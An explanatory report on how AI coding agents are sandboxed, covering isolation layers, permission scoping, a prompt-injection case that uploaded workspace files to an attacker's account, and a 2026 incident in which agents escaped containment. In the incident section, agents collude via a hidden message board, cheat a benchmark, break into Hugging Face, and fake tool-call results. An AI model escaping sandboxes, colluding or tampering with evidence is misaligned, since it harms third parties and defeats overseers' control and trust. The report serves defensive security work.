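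OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, has a second model answer the requests. In tests on synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, including the theft of secrets, but 90.2% when the researchers added categories such as destructive deletion. They considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter. Without a comparable test of people, these figures don't show whether the model is a better reviewer than a tired developer, but it doesn't tire after many requests. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect it to provide deterministic guarantees or to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

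### Who can grant an exception

A sandbox offers less protection if a process outside it can exempt commands from it, as the Claude Code process can. Anthropic points out that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox. An attacker who can get an exemption this way doesn't need to find a flaw in the operating system.

Exceptions to a sandbox's limits can be common even when it works as intended. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the other 720 needed permission to go outside it. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of those refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The operating system's limits didn't confine the approved actions, about 7% of the total, so protection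 there depended on the reviewer's judgement.

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers and concluded that asking them to approve exceptions would be unreasonable, because they are less likely than developers to understand a shell command. The original version had no outside process that could grant an exception, so there was no reviewer for an attacker or a misbehaving model to persuade. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, and says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach.

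Developers can get closer to Cowork's original arrangement by turning off retries outside the sandbox in Claude Code, or by setting Codex never to ask for approval while leaving its sandbox on. They then have to decide in advance what the agent will need, because nobody can approve an exception during the session. In OpenAI's snapshot, a sandbox with no exceptions would have blocked all 720 requests, not just the seven the reviewer refused, unless staff had widened its limits beforehand.

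## Whether isolation holds against a model that can find software flaws

If a sandbox allows no exceptions, an adversarial model cannot get out by persuading someone to grant one. It must find a flaw in the software that enforces the limits or in a service that the limits let it use. Agents at OpenAI found both kinds of flaw in the summer of 2026.

### What enforces each form of isolation

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, a request that the operating system's kernel grants or refuses. The forms of isolation differ mainly in which software handles these requests and what else that software controls.

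In a process sandbox, the laptop's ordinary kernel applies an extra policy to the agent's commands. Claude Code uses Apple's Seatbelt for this on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. The developer's credential is still on the same disk, and the kernel blocks the agent from reading it while still allowing the developer's other programs to. If the agent took control of the kernel through a flaw, it could read the credential at once.

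A container's system calls go to the host's kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a serious flaw in the code behind any one of them may be enough to let a program escape the container. Operators can reduce this risk with seccomp, a Linux feature that can block the calls a program doesn't need.

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, places a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program on the host and handles most of the container's system calls itself, so the host kernel receives a much smaller range of requests. To escape, an agent would usually have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor can still reach. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat product. That code runs on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session, and never touches the user's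 own machine.

In a virtual machine, the agent's system calls go to a guest kernel that nothing outside the machine uses. An agent that takes over this kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, it must find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices, such as disks and network cards, through which the guest exchanges data with the host. These are usually much smaller targets than a full kernel, but they can also contain flaws.

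A separate computer shares no kernel or hypervisor with the developer's laptop, so an agent there would have no software route to the credential without a network connection. But most agents need some connection, so the protection then depends on every service that answers the agent's requests.

| Form of isolation | What enforces the limits | What the operator must trust | What the agent must break to reach the host's other files |
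|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel, the sandboxing tool and its policy | The kernel or the sandboxing tool |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, the container software and the list of mounted folders | The kernel or the container software |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor and the host's kernel | gVisor, the parts of the kernel it uses and the mounted folders | Usually gVisor and then the kernel |
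| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the mounted folders | The hypervisor or a virtual device |
| Separate computer | Physical separation | The network and every service the agent can reach | A service or another machine on the network |

A bad setting can defeat any of these forms of isolation. If the operator mounts the whole home directory in a virtual machine, the agent can read the credential without exploiting a software flaw. Operators can also combine the forms. OpenAI ran containers inside virtual machines for the tests that led to the July incident.

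### What survives inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine is best judged by what remains protected after the agent has taken it over completely. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, under the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system. The virtual machine can access only two mounted folders on the host: the workspace folder that the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings.

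In the original design, Claude ran inside the guest as an ordinary Linux user. If it found a flaw in the guest kernel and used it to gain full administrator rights, it might turn off the four isolation mechanisms that depend on that kernel. Anthropic kept those four minimal because it relies mainly on the two mechanisms outside the guest.

| What the user wants to protect | After the agent gains full control of the guest |
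|---|---|
| Files outside the mounted folders | Still out of reach unless the hypervisor or the folder sharing also fails |
| Credentials in the host's keychain | Still out of reach, because Cowork never copies them into the guest |
| The session token that Cowork gives the guest | Available to the agent, but with narrow permissions, and Anthropic can revoke it separately from the user's own |
| Files in the workspace folder | Exposed, as most of them were before |
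| Anything that only the guest's kernel protects | Exposed |

The developer's cloud credential would therefore be safer in Cowork than behind a process sandbox, even if both kernels had the same number of flaws. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw in the process sandbox can reach the credential file directly. In Cowork, the same flaw gives the agent control of a machine that doesn't contain the file, and the agent needs another flaw to get out of that machine.

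The hypervisor doesn't isolate all of Cowork. Anthropic moved local tool servers, as well as the agent's main loop, out of the virtual machine. The servers had been hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install and lets administrators decide which to allow. An agent that found a flaw in one of these servers might reach the user's computer without attacking the hypervisor.

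The code that shares folders is also part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic warns that this code must work out where a link leads before it checks whether the path is permitted, because a link inside the workspace could point to a file outside it. If the code checks the path first, even a perfect hypervisor would not correct the mistake.

One of Cowork's newer safeguards, a proxy that checks requests to Anthropic's own servers, runs inside the guest virtual machine. Anthropic put it there because Cowork's requests can be distinguished from others only inside the virtual machine, not at Anthropic's servers. An agent with full control of the guest might be able to tamper with this proxy.

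### Anthropic's old and new components

Anthropic has found the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor dependable across its products. However, a proxy it wrote to control which network destinations Claude could use failed, letting data out through a permitted destination. Anthropic concludes that the layer a developer builds itself is the weakest, and explains that well-resourced attackers had been testing the older components for much longer than AI agents have existed. It had expected something like this, and before launching code execution in claude.ai it focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

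This experience is useful, but it is better evidence about the proxy than about the hypervisor. An attacker who can leave through a weak proxy has no reason to spend weeks attacking a stronger hypervisor, so the hypervisor may have held partly because nobody needed to break it. Anthropic doesn't report how often a capable agent seriously tried.

The rule about home-made components was also too narrow, because the service through which OpenAI's agents got out in July was an established commercial product from another company.

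### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests its models in cloud containers. Each container gives an agent a computer with a shell and often a browser, while separate controls restrict the agent's network access. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and let staff trace network activity to its source. In most tests, the agents were also supposed to have no contact with one another.

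Agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package sites directly, so it hosted a service that fetched and stored packages for them. The service could reach the internet even though the containers could not. Many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential. In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this arrangement "a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing packages.

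The package service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor its developer knew about.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around the same time an OpenAI team sees some of the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
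| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 9 July | Two agents independently gain full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which gain administrator control of one of its research clusters the same day |

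Agents had unintended internet access 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known routes and replaced the service, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new version came online. Few of those hours involved any testing. The first agents whose transcripts outside investigators studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website six minutes after midnight.

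Those investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found an unauthorised message board in the package service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because isolation between the agents failed, every agent on the board could use a flaw as soon as one had found it, instead of having to find its own way out. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

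No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make it look legitimate, because they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores. A designer who tried to list in advance what an agent could gain by escaping would probably not have thought of this motive.

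At Hugging Face, the agents combined leaked user credentials with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a server, they had administrator or host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Inside OpenAI, they took over a research cluster and created connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

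OpenAI shut down the tests and eventually removed the package service from its research containers. It required all workloads in that system to run in micro-VMs and at first denied them any outbound network access. Its longer-term design sets independent network limits at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and workloads can't change either. High-risk workloads are not allowed internet access, either directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific tasks. OpenAI is also hardening, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

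METR's evidence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the tampering it observed never affected its graders' and monitors' logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a tool call. They did this by escaping their containers and replacing part of the system that ran their tools. All the cases were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, but in METR's data, agents could alter evidence that a reviewer would use.

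METR and Redwood did not assess how well the safeguards worked. Their staff spent six days on site at OpenAI, covered a period OpenAI had chosen, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The explanation of how containment broke down therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings.

### Whether the isolation failed

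On the simplest reading, isolation failed, and the sandbox was not a real boundary. OpenAI tried to keep a group of agents off the internet and apart from one another, and failed at both. On 9 July, two agents also escaped their sandboxes and took full control of the virtual machines around them. Ten days later, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container belonging to the package service and take over the machine underneath.

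Another reading is that the isolation mostly worked as well as it could, but OpenAI drew the boundary in the wrong place. Rapid7, a security company, argues that any package mirror, proxy or test system between a capable agent and the internet is part of the security boundary. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes the same argument in its title. Both companies sell products to people who build and secure software, so they benefit when customers worry about such services, but OpenAI's own account supports their argument.

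The strongest support comes from 9 July, when an agent took control of its virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out only through the package service. Agents had also reached the internet through that service in May and on 8 July, before the first takeover of a virtual machine that OpenAI records. Breaking the containers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for internet access. OpenAI also doesn't describe any escape through a hypervisor.

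The message board is an even clearer case, because at first it required no flaw. Agents wrote notes with the shared credential that OpenAI had given them. Even after the rebuild, according to METR, they could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that the package service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, but OpenAI was relying on it to do so. Someone who judged boundaries by what the vendor promises to repair, as one can with Microsoft's list for Windows, might have caught this in advance by asking whether the service's developer had promised to keep hostile users apart.

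There is also some evidence that isolation can hold against these agents. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open on the internet, and had full control inside the customer's container. They used it as a relay for several days. Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The agents may not have tried hard to break out, since the container already gave them the internet access they needed.

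Blaming the exposed service explains the route out better, but it can become an excuse. If an operator adds each failed component to the boundary after an escape, it can always say that the agent got out through something it should have included, and no boundary ever counts as having failed. The explanation is useful only if the operator lists the boundary's components before the agent starts. For OpenAI's sandbox, that list would have included the package service, the shared credential, the network controls and the underlying kernels. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but it evidently did not find the flaws in the exposed service.

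Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI had a reasonable purpose for the proxy, which kept containers from contacting public package sites directly. But an operator can often install approved packages before a test begins and then run it without a proxy. Some tasks would fail because they needed a package nobody had predicted, but that seems a minor drawback in a test of how well models can attack software.

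### How long a boundary lasts when AI finds flaws faster

In its July statement, OpenAI said that AI was speeding up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and that advanced models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) goes further and states that most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit.

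These claims are about software in general, so an operator can't infer from them how many ways there are to escape a particular virtual machine. A small hypervisor that specialists have attacked for years may have far fewer flaws than most programs.

The average number of usable escape flaws in a single boundary at any moment is the rate at which people or models find new ones multiplied by how long each stays usable before the operator installs a fix. If they find four a year and each stays usable for a month, the average is 4 × 1/12, or about 0.33. If the discoveries are independent, the boundary has no usable flaw about 72% of the time (e^−0.33 ≈ 0.72).

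If AI increases the rate of discovery to 24 a year while repairs still take a month, the average rises to two usable flaws, and the boundary is sound only 14% of the time. To get back to 72%, the operator would have to cut the repair time to about five days. These numbers are invented, but a company that keeps repairing at its old speed can end up with a much weaker boundary even though its design hasn't changed.

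Both of July's main failures fit this pattern. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was recent and public, so protection depended on how quickly the machine was updated. The Linux kernel is about as old and as heavily attacked as any component in the system, but that did not protect a machine running a vulnerable version. The package service's developer did not know about the flaws in it, and no fix existed. An agent that finds such a flaw and doesn't report it can keep using it until someone else discovers it or notices the damage, and faster updates can't shorten that period.

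Defenders can search for flaws too. They can examine their own systems before any agent runs in them, often with the source code, and can permanently fix the flaws they find. After the incident, OpenAI used its models to search its infrastructure for flaws and reported those they found in the package service. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a new version listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The company plans to run such tests regularly, partly because ordinary changes to a system can reopen gaps that engineers have closed.

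If flaws are scarce enough, this kind of search could eventually leave a component with almost none that a model can find. That is more plausible for a small hypervisor whose code rarely changes than for a large package service that gains features every month. The defender's models must also be about as good as the model in the sandbox, but in July OpenAI was testing an internal model that outsiders could not use. Even a very good search can't prove that no flaws remain.

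### What a proof covers

Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a specified kind. An engineer states precisely what the program must do or never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it complies. A program called a proof checker confirms every step. The method has existed for decades, but it has been too expensive for most software.

The best-known formally verified operating system kernel is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small kernel that leaves most functions to separate programs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so at the same rate per line of code, verifying it would take nearly 70,000 person-years. A process sandbox or an ordinary container relies on a kernel of roughly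 that size, while a virtual machine can rely on something much smaller.

AI has begun to change how much work it takes to prove properties of software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, to produce proofs about existing software. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Each test uses a small program to pass the inputs to the library. These tests can try only some of the possible inputs, and Claude's task was to turn them into proofs that cover every input up to a certain size.

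According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory that it should not). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could prove anything.

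The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person could review that much, but no one has to, because a program checks the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction*, before the project, that a model does no harm by writing nonsense in a proof, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small, and engineers can verify it separately. An operator could therefore accept a proof from a model they considered adversarial, provided the model could not change the checker or the statement it was proving.

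Claude's proofs cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use, so a function that no test calls may still contain an error. The test programs run one thread at a time, while many real programs run several at once. The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops use, running on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. They don't directly apply to the same library compiled for the developer's laptop, which is a different program. If the real hardware or kernel behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may fail even on RISC-V.

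seL4's proofs have a different scope. They show that the kernel's code matches a specification of how it should behave, and further proofs show that the specification keeps programs apart when someone has configured the system correctly. This is much closer to what an operator wants from a boundary. But the proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and the original version also took the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code on trust.

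For containing agents, the most promising use of proofs is on a small component that everything else depends on, such as a hypervisor or the code that shares folders with a virtual machine. Attackers often escape through memory errors, so proving that such a component has none would remove a large class of flaws, however clever the model became. This would have helped less with the package service, where agents gained administrator rights because the service accepted a request it should have refused. A program can make that mistake without any memory error. Preventing it would require a proof about permissions, and somebody would first have to specify exactly who may do what. A proof of correctness would not have prevented the message board, because the service was working as its developer intended when agents left their first notes.

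## Harm that passes through permitted routes

Claude Cowork's network filter also worked as Anthropic intended, but files still left the user's computer for another party's account through an address Anthropic had approved. The agent didn't have to break out of its virtual machine.

### Files sent through an approved address

Cowork can't function without Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's models and services, so its filter allowed traffic to the API's address. In a case that an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's workspace folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's servers. The filter allowed the upload because its destination was permitted, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

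Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", but later in the same post it says the filter failed. Both statements are fair, because the filter allowed approved addresses and refused the rest, as specified, but the specification was wrong. It was based on the assumption that an address was a single trusted recipient, when anyone with an Anthropic account could receive files there.

Anthropic now thinks of an approved address as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent can use every function available to it there. Cowork needed to query a model, but the same approval let it upload files to any account. An operator reviewing approved addresses therefore has to ask what a stranger could receive at each one, as well as whether its owner is reputable. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* similarly warns Claude Code users that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak.

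Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy rejects an attacker's key, so Claude can no longer use one to upload files to the attacker's account. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic could tie requests to the session because it runs the service and issues the tokens. A developer who approves another company's service needs something similar for that service, such as Anthropic's GitHub proxy for cloud sessions, which restricts pushes to one branch. Without such a proxy, the approval covers whatever the service offers to anyone who can log in.

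### Settings that took effect too early

Permitted routes can also bring harm in. Developers often open unfamiliar projects, for instance to review a colleague's changes. The Claude Code flaws made this dangerous by letting a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records one such flaw and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. An attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is the situation the trust prompt was for. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) records a related flaw. Claude Code took its permission mode from settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a stranger's project could affect whether the user saw it.

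The flaws Anthropic describes in Claude Code were ordinary software errors, unlike the problem with Cowork's filter. Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had consented, and Anthropic fixed this by making it wait. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet. The repaired prompt still controls only whether the project's settings take effect, so if a user trusts a folder by mistake, its hooks can run with that user's permissions.

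Files that an agent writes can also cause harm later, when trusted programs outside its sandbox act on them. Pillar Security found this problem in several coding agents over several months of research, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products, while Google rated two of its own as less severe and did not patch them.

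### Access and outcomes

In all these cases the safeguard limited the agent's access to files, services and functions, while the user cared about an outcome. A boundary on outcomes would guarantee that a particular harm doesn't happen, whichever permitted actions the agent combines.

In an example from *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes existing events to do so. The paper's access control system can prevent this if the user has granted permission only to read the calendar and create events. If the task requires permission to change events, the system can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the user didn't. Sharma and Grossman say that access control can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that they are correct, and they call access control "necessary but insufficient"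 for broader security goals.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, express the stronger requirement mathematically. In simplified form, let P be the set of effects that the approved policy permits and E the set of effects that the credentials and checks actually allow. The controls preserve the policy only if

E ⊆ P

so that everything the controls allow is something the policy permits. Suppose a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver a confidential file to Bob. That delivery is in E but not in P. In Cowork's case, P contained calls to Anthropic's API on the user's behalf, while E also contained calls on an attacker's behalf. The repair removed those extra calls from E.

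Checking each action separately is not enough to meet the condition. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, letting each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared record and reserve the purchase for one agent before either can act.

It is also hard to write down every effect a tool can have. Zhou and Zhang say software can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are described in a suitably restricted formal language and no action can bypass the controls. Those descriptions can go out of date. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company, its name and arguments may stay the same, but the old approval no longer covers what it does.

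Sometimes a boundary on access is enough to guarantee an outcome. If the operator keeps the developer's cloud credential out of the virtual machine, and the agent has no other way to get it, the agent can't misuse it. The operator can withhold the credential because the task doesn't require it. The agent does need to read the project's code, so the operator can't protect the code in the same way.

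### What the example agent can still do

Suppose the developer has approved one code-hosting site, where anyone can open an account. The table compares two arrangements, assuming that neither allows exceptions and that the software enforcing the limits has no flaws.

| | Shell commands in Claude Code's process sandbox | Whole agent in a virtual machine with the project folder mounted |
|---|---|---|
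| May read | Almost the whole laptop, including the credential | The project folder and the virtual machine's own files |
| May write | The project folder and a temporary directory | The project folder and the virtual machine's own files |
| May contact | The code-hosting site | The code-hosting site and the model provider |
| Credential goes to an unapproved server | Excluded by the network filter | Excluded, because the credential is absent |
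| Credential goes to a stranger's account on the code-hosting site | Possible | Excluded, because the credential is absent |
| Project code goes to a stranger's account on that site | Possible | Possible |
| Agent deletes the project's code or adds a flaw to it | Possible | Possible |
| Agent directly changes the developer's files outside the project | Excluded | Excluded |
| Someone outside the sandbox later runs harmful code the agent wrote | Possible | Possible |

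In the process sandbox, approving the code-hosting site weakens the credential's protection, even though the developer may have thought of the site only as a place to fetch code. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may also be able to reach unapproved hosts, because the network filter's default proxy relies on the hostname a program supplies. In the virtual machine, neither weakness exposes the credential. But if the developer has left a copy in the project folder, the agent can read it in both the sandbox and the virtual machine.

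The harms that remain possible in both columns come from access the agent needs for its work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that any approach that allows outgoing network traffic can leak what the agent can read, and any approach that mounts the project as writable lets the agent alter the code. Isolation also doesn't change what goes to the model provider. A company that doesn't want the provider to receive a file has to keep the agent from reading it.

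Vendors don't promise to fix all harm done through permitted routes. For example, Microsoft's commitment to fix Application Control bypasses excludes those that use permitted programs. Likewise, an agent that deletes the project using a permitted shell has crossed no boundary.

### The cost of closing every route

An operator could prevent the remaining harms by removing the project folder and cutting off the network, but then the agent couldn't write the developer's code. Critics of strict containment can therefore argue that any useful agent will have access it could misuse. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that the container that runs code in claude.ai keeps potential damage to a minimum but also limits what Claude can do.

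*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested giving an agent only the permissions each task appears to need. The dataset had 600 office tasks at an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it required out of a possible 15. Compared with granting all 15, limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by severity. Adding a classifier that predicted each task's needs from its description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

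But the classifier denied at least one necessary permission on 21% of the 100 held-out tasks, where an agent would have had to ask for more access or fail. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should deny a necessary permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and also meet a standard for precision, but no tested setting did both. The 84.4% also counts permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, so some of the apparent security gain is lost usefulness. Results might differ for coding tasks, especially when an agent can't know what it needs until it has explored its environment.

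The classifier is also a model, and Noyan says it will grant too much if an attacker has poisoned the description it reads. The department limits still hold in that case, but they removed much less of the exposure than the classifier did.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging authorization systems by how many attacks they prevent and also by their false denials, delays and burden on users. That seems right, because users who keep being denied access they need will look for ways to turn the system off.

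### Narrower permissions and read-only access

The objection is strongest against removing a whole tool or service, but an operator can often remove only the functions that the task doesn't need. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes basing permissions on the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test doesn't get write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

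According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts in Codex's cloud tasks have full internet access and can download packages before the agent takes over, but the agent has none by default. A user who turns access on can restrict it to certain domains and to types of request that normally only retrieve information. Limiting the request types is useful because OpenAI's ready-made list of common domains includes GitHub and other sites where strangers can open accounts. Blocking the usual upload requests removes much of the agent's ability to send data to these sites, although even a request to read a page sends some information to the server.

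A narrower rule can also make an agent more useful. In a proof of concept, Noyan replaced the classifier's decisions about sending external email with a fixed list of approved recipients. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission fell from 21% to 18%.

The choice of plan matters too. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that analyses approved records locally with one that retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside service. If both produce an adequate report, the agent should use the local plan, which discloses less. A system that only removes unneeded permissions from the plan it receives might approve the outside service because that plan depends on it.

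Read-only access works well where the agent's main job is to analyse or propose. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change live data. Cowork lets users mount folders as read-only, or in a mode that allows writing but not deletion. In the second mode, an agent might still ruin a document by overwriting its contents.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only GitHub tools and no secrets, and it can propose changes but not make them. According to GitHub's overview, after checks on the proposed output, a separate job with limited permissions applies only the kinds of change that the workflow declared in advance. The agent can still propose a bad change of a permitted kind, so the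 result depends on how good the checks are.

### Short-lived credentials

Some tasks require a credential. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs an API key to upload a finished program to a server. An access rule can only grant or withhold the key, but the operator wants the agent to use it only for that upload. Information-flow control could enforce that limit, but nobody knows how to track data precisely through a language model. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that avoid part of the problem by having an interpreter outside the model track the data.

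A simpler remedy is to make the credential less valuable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that agents don't hold lasting secrets that could leak through logs or other output. Zhou and Zhang also describe a design in which the agent never holds the credential. A custodian keeps it, checks that the user has approved a specific operation, and carries out that operation itself.

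*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested permissions that expire when part of a task ends. In one example, an agent needs to edit a second source file to finish a change. The agent gets access to the file when it reaches that step and loses access once the tests pass. A comparison system granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the tasks equally well. The system with expiring permissions refused all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while all ten succeeded in the comparison system.

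The refusals are unsurprising, since the system was built to reject expired permissions. The equal task success is more informative, because it suggests that permissions can expire without making an agent less useful. But the tests were small, and someone had to specify in advance which permissions each task might need and when they should end. Expiry also doesn't prevent misuse while a permission is active, and withdrawing access afterwards won't recover a file the agent has already sent to a stranger.

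### Treating the agent's work as untrusted

A coding agent has to write code that people will eventually run. The operator can let the agent write freely in its own workspace and check its work when it reaches a more trusted system. GitHub does this for the Copilot cloud agent. Automated workflows may have access to secrets, so by default they don't run on changes that Copilot pushes, and GitHub tells users to inspect the changes before running the workflows.

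Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists further limits. The agent can push only to branches reserved for it, so it can't change the main version of the code directly. A person with write access must approve the workflows before they run. The person who requested the work can't approve the agent's pull request (its proposal to merge the changes), so where a project requires approval, someone else has to review it. This review would help in a case like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the user passed on harmful instructions in good faith, but only if the harm was in the code and hadn't already happened while the agent was running.

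The same caution applies to files on a developer's own machine. Anthropic advises users who run an unattended session to review the writable paths afterward. An agent that can edit its own configuration files could loosen the limits on its next session. An operator can block those edits with little loss, since few coding tasks require them. Ordinary source code is harder to protect, because changing it is the agent's job and a reviewer may miss a well-hidden flaw.

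## When layered safeguards multiply and when they do not

An operator who doubts that one reviewer will find a well-hidden flaw in an agent's code can add a second. If the first reviewer misses a share p of harmful changes, the second misses a share q, and their errors are independent, then both miss a share pq. For example, if each misses one harmful change in ten, both miss one in a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguards that can each stop an action alone, such as a classifier and a network filter.

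Several weak safeguards can outperform one strong one if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one safety technique that has a 1% chance of failing to ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 10%, ten times higher than for the single technique.

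The miss rates of two safeguards multiply only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that learning the first missed an action doesn't change the chance that the second missed it too. Buying them from different vendors or running them as separate programs doesn't guarantee independence.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making a model well behaved, mostly through training, and seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions are:

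- developers will not pay the cost of safety
- capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- narrow training, for instance on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour
- judging work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
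|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
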